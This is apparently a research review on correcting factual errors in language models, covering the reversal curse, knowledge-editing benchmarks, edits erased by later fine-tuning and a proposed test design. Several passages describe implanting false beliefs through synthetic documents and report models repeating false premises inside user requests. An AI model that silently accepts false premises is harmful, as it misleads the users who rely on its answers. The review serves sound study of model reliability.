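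*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that can overcome the reversal curse. The methods worked only when training also required the model to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact usable in both directions.

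Supervised fine-tuning on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" trains the model to produce "Canberra" after "Australia", but not "Australia" after "Canberra". Adding "Canberra is the capital of Australia" to the training text covers the other direction.

A model may already know the reversed fact from pretraining, so the reversed question can be too easy. A harder test is "Which country has Sydney as its capital?" A model that answers "Australia" still makes the original error in reverse. Penalising the token "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" does not directly train the model against that answer, because the wrong token here is "Australia".

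The reversal curse may also depend on how a model first learned its facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models from scratch on synthetic networks of related facts. Some developed an internal structure that let them infer reversed facts they had never seen. Edits to these models carried over to related facts, while edits to models without the structure led to contradictions. A developer correcting an existing model can't easily change how it represents relations, so it is more practical to state the corrected fact in both directions in the training text.

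### Consequences of the corrected fact

RippleEdits, a common test of an edit's consequences, includes two ways of combining an edited fact with others. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. For Australia's capital, comparable questions would be "How many people live in Australia's capital?" and "What is the capital of the country where Uluru stands?"

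*SUIT* (2025) gives results for three editing methods after 100 single edits about well-known subjects:

| Questions answered correctly (%) | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 21.0 | 25.7 | 18.8 |
| Facts about the new answer | 48.2 | 49.7 | 25.6 |
| The edited fact, reached through another subject | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other facts about the same subject | 59.7 | 50.0 | 22.0 |

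The scores of exactly zero for all three methods should be read with caution, because they could come from having very few usable questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows how this can happen. RippleEdits first checks whether the edit itself worked, and MEMIT often failed that check when names had several tokens. For two models, a fair comparison of logical consequences between two versions of the method could use only nine and eight facts, respectively.

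The choice of score matters here too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on 200 questions that need two to four steps of reasoning, with a larger advantage on questions that need more steps. But a model passed if it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. If the new answer is Canberra and the old one is Sydney, a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.02, Sydney 0.01 and Melbourne 0.90 would pass and still answer Melbourne. The method also received the other changed facts in each chain of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that one edit spreads by itself.

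Most of these edits replace true facts with false ones, which conflict with related facts the model has learned. Correcting Australia's capital to Canberra should be easier, because the model's training data probably included the fact that the Australian parliament meets there. HalluEditBench is a more relevant test because it replaces real errors with true answers. Even so, most editing methods made models worse at questions needing two to six steps. Supplying the correct fact in the prompt helped slightly. The models could answer some of these questions before editing, perhaps because they had memorised the answers separately. A right answer after editing therefore doesn't prove that the model used the correction.

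### Practical tasks and long texts

Slocum and colleagues tested whether facts a model learns in training affect its work on tasks that don't mention them. They used 24 false facts, including the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training the model on that claim, they gave it tasks that depended on the temperature, including writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

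They compared three ways of changing Llama 3.3 70B:

- a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 for each fact;
- AlphaEdit, after splitting a longer account of the fact into single-sentence edits;
- fine-tuning on synthetic documents, as in their experiment with warnings.

The prompt and the documents changed the model's answers on these indirect tasks, except when the fact was egregiously false. AlphaEdit usually didn't, but it is better suited to single facts than to the detailed stories used here. The model already favoured many of the claims about events after its training data ended, so high scores on those claims are weaker evidence that the training worked.

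Training on varied documents made the fact generalize further than training on paraphrases of one account. For the Australian correction, this suggests training on texts about embassies, elections and government offices in Canberra as well as on rewordings of the question. However, 40,000 documents is a lot of text for one fact, and the researchers had to mix in ordinary web pages and tag each document to keep the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated answers.

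None of these tests measures how often an error returns in a long answer. Each mention of the capital is another chance for the error to return, and a text that never names the capital can't get it wrong, so a developer should count the mentions as well as the errors.

### Pressure from a user

A correct answer is less useful if the model withdraws it when a user objects. Slocum and colleagues told the trained models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the implanted fact over four turns. Facts from the documents mostly survived both tests unless they contradicted basic world knowledge. Facts from the prompt often did not survive.

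Having the model reason for longer hardly changed how often it gave false answers either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six false facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case it considered the usual temperature of 350°F and still chose 450°F. A developer therefore can't count on longer reasoning to remove a memorised error.

Results also varied between tests of the same fact. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Measurements of the model's internals were also mixed. A standard classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones usually labelled the implanted claims true. A classifier trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible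 ones. The researchers note that this second classifier may have detected traces of the training process rather than disbelief.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compares putting false facts in the prompt with training models on them. In one example, New York is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. The researchers asked for a travel itinerary, the highest national capital in North America, and the city's height above sea level. On questions like the last two, a model trained to accept facts from its prompt did nearly as well as models trained on the individual facts, except on events after its knowledge cutoff. It did worse when the question assumed the real facts, such as one about ferries on New York's Atlantic coast, and when the user objected twice.

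The researchers also counted an answer as a failure if the model cited the prompt as its source. This made a large difference for Qwen3.6-27B, which followed the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Citing the prompt would do no harm in an ordinary correction, since the user still gets the right answer. The weakness under pressure matters more, and HalluEditBench found it too. Supplying the fact in the prompt worked well on most of its tests but poorly when the user kept insisting that the answer was wrong.

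### False claims inside a request

Users can also reintroduce an error without arguing for it, for example by asking for "a 50-word caption for my slide on Sydney, Australia's capital, with no extra comments". In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models often repeat false claims in such requests even when they would correct those claims if they appeared alone. They call this correction suppression.

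They wrote 300 false premises, such as that Elon Musk is the president of Stanford University, and presented each one alone. They then put each premise in up to ten realistic requests, which combined a background ("I'm writing a paper"), a format and an instruction to leave out extra comments. The last column of the table covers only the premises that the model corrected when they were presented alone.

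| Model | Corrected alone (%) | Not corrected in at least one request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 19.3 |

A premise counted as suppressed if the model treated it as fact, without hedging, in any of the ten requests, so these rates don't mean that GPT-5.1 repeats nine in ten false claims. If every request carried the same independent risk, rates of 19% and 90% would correspond to about 2% and 20% per request. The actual risk per request was probably higher for some premises, because the median number of requests before the first failure was only one to four. The instruction to avoid extra comments suppressed corrections the most, so the models failed partly because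 they did what the user asked.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models register the error but don't act on it. Part of their evidence is that the models' internal states at the false claim were nearly identical whether it appeared alone or in a request. This is weak evidence, since the words were identical too. Their experiment on 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had failed to correct in requests is stronger evidence. With a fixed vector added to its internal state as it wrote, the model corrected 58% of them, without being taught any new facts.

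A model could therefore learn that Canberra is the capital, answer every direct question correctly and still write the caption about Sydney. Training on prompts that contain the false claim might help, particularly if some of them are ordinary tasks instead of direct questions, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Further training

Developers often train a model again for a new task after correcting it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects edited facts across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The later training used commonsense reasoning or multi-step questions unrelated to the edits.

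Fine-tuning made most edits less reliable. In the worst case that the researchers highlight, AlphaEdit had installed 1,000 facts in Llama 2 with 93% success, and LoRA training then reduced this to 50%. MEMIT's edits often lasted better. With 100 edits to the same model, LoRA training lowered MEMIT's success rate by about 10 points and AlphaEdit's by about 35. There were a few exceptions to the decline, including one where full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL raised the success rate by about 3 points.

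Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's design makes its edits fragile. AlphaEdit places edits in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, to avoid disturbing that knowledge. Later training can then overwrite them without raising its own loss.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that during later fine-tuning, models kept the facts they had learned in pretraining fairly well but lost more of the edited ones, so general forgetting doesn't fully explain the loss. Facts taught through SFT may be more or less durable than these edits, so a developer should repeat the tests after every round of training.

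Further corrections are also a form of later training. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 corrections in a row and then tested them all. FT-M had a success rate of 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%, but FT-M passed only about 9% of the checks on unrelated facts. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, the first 20 corrections worked well at first but became much less effective as the researchers added more. Testing each correction only just after making it would not have shown this decline.

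### One corrected fact and general truthfulness

All of these tests concern a fact that the developer trained the model on. Training on many corrections might also make a model more truthful about other facts, but that claim needs separate evidence, such as a better answer about the capital of Kazakhstan, which wasn't in the training data. Answering "Canberra" to a reworded question is evidence only that the model learned the trained correction.

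The second kind of improvement is limited, because correcting a hundred capitals doesn't teach a model the capital of another country. Training can still help the model recall facts it half knows, as it did for PaLM 2-S, or teach it to make fewer claims. FactTune's gains on people and medical conditions outside its training set could have come from either effect.

A model can also learn a general habit that looks like knowledge. In the prompt study, the model learned to accept new false facts, though how often it did so depended on their source. After training on 4,000 facts, it accepted without citing the prompt about 76% of new facts from the same generator, but only about 60% of facts from two public datasets.

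To test whether corrections make a model more truthful, a developer could train one copy on corrections and another on the same number of facts that the model already answered correctly. Both copies would then answer questions from a different source about subjects that appeared in neither training set. If they improve equally, the corrections didn't cause the improvement. The developer should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because a model can reduce its error rate just by answering less often.

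### Which of these tests the penalty methods have faced

The experiments on penalties for false or doubtful tokens cover only a small part of this list.

| Test | Evidence on penalties |
|---|---|
| Same question | BERT on negated facts, with the true sentence in its context |
| Paraphrase | None |
| Reversed question | None |
| Consequence | None |
| Long text | Summaries, with the source text supplied |
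| Pressure from a user | None |
| Further training | BERT's gain was small after training on larger datasets |
| Unrelated facts | BERT's recall of ordinary facts stayed about the same |

PRISM doesn't fill the gaps, because its factual tests supplied documents that could contain the answer. The large comparisons by Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Slocum and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues don't fill them either. They tested fine-tuning and several kinds of editing, but none included a penalty on the old answer. There is a little more evidence for preference training, mainly from tests on biographies of people outside the training set, but those tests don't check whether correcting a particular error also corrects its other forms.

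A direct test would start with a few hundred errors that a model makes consistently. The researcher would train one copy on the true answers, a second on the same answers with larger steps, and a third on the same answers plus a penalty on the false ones. Comparing the third copy with the second would show whether the penalty does more than a larger SFT step. The researcher would then run all seven tests on each copy in free generation, and repeat the training several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

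The researcher should record how often each copy gives the right answer, the old error or a new error. The test should also include questions whose right answer is the penalised name, such as which city has the Opera House.
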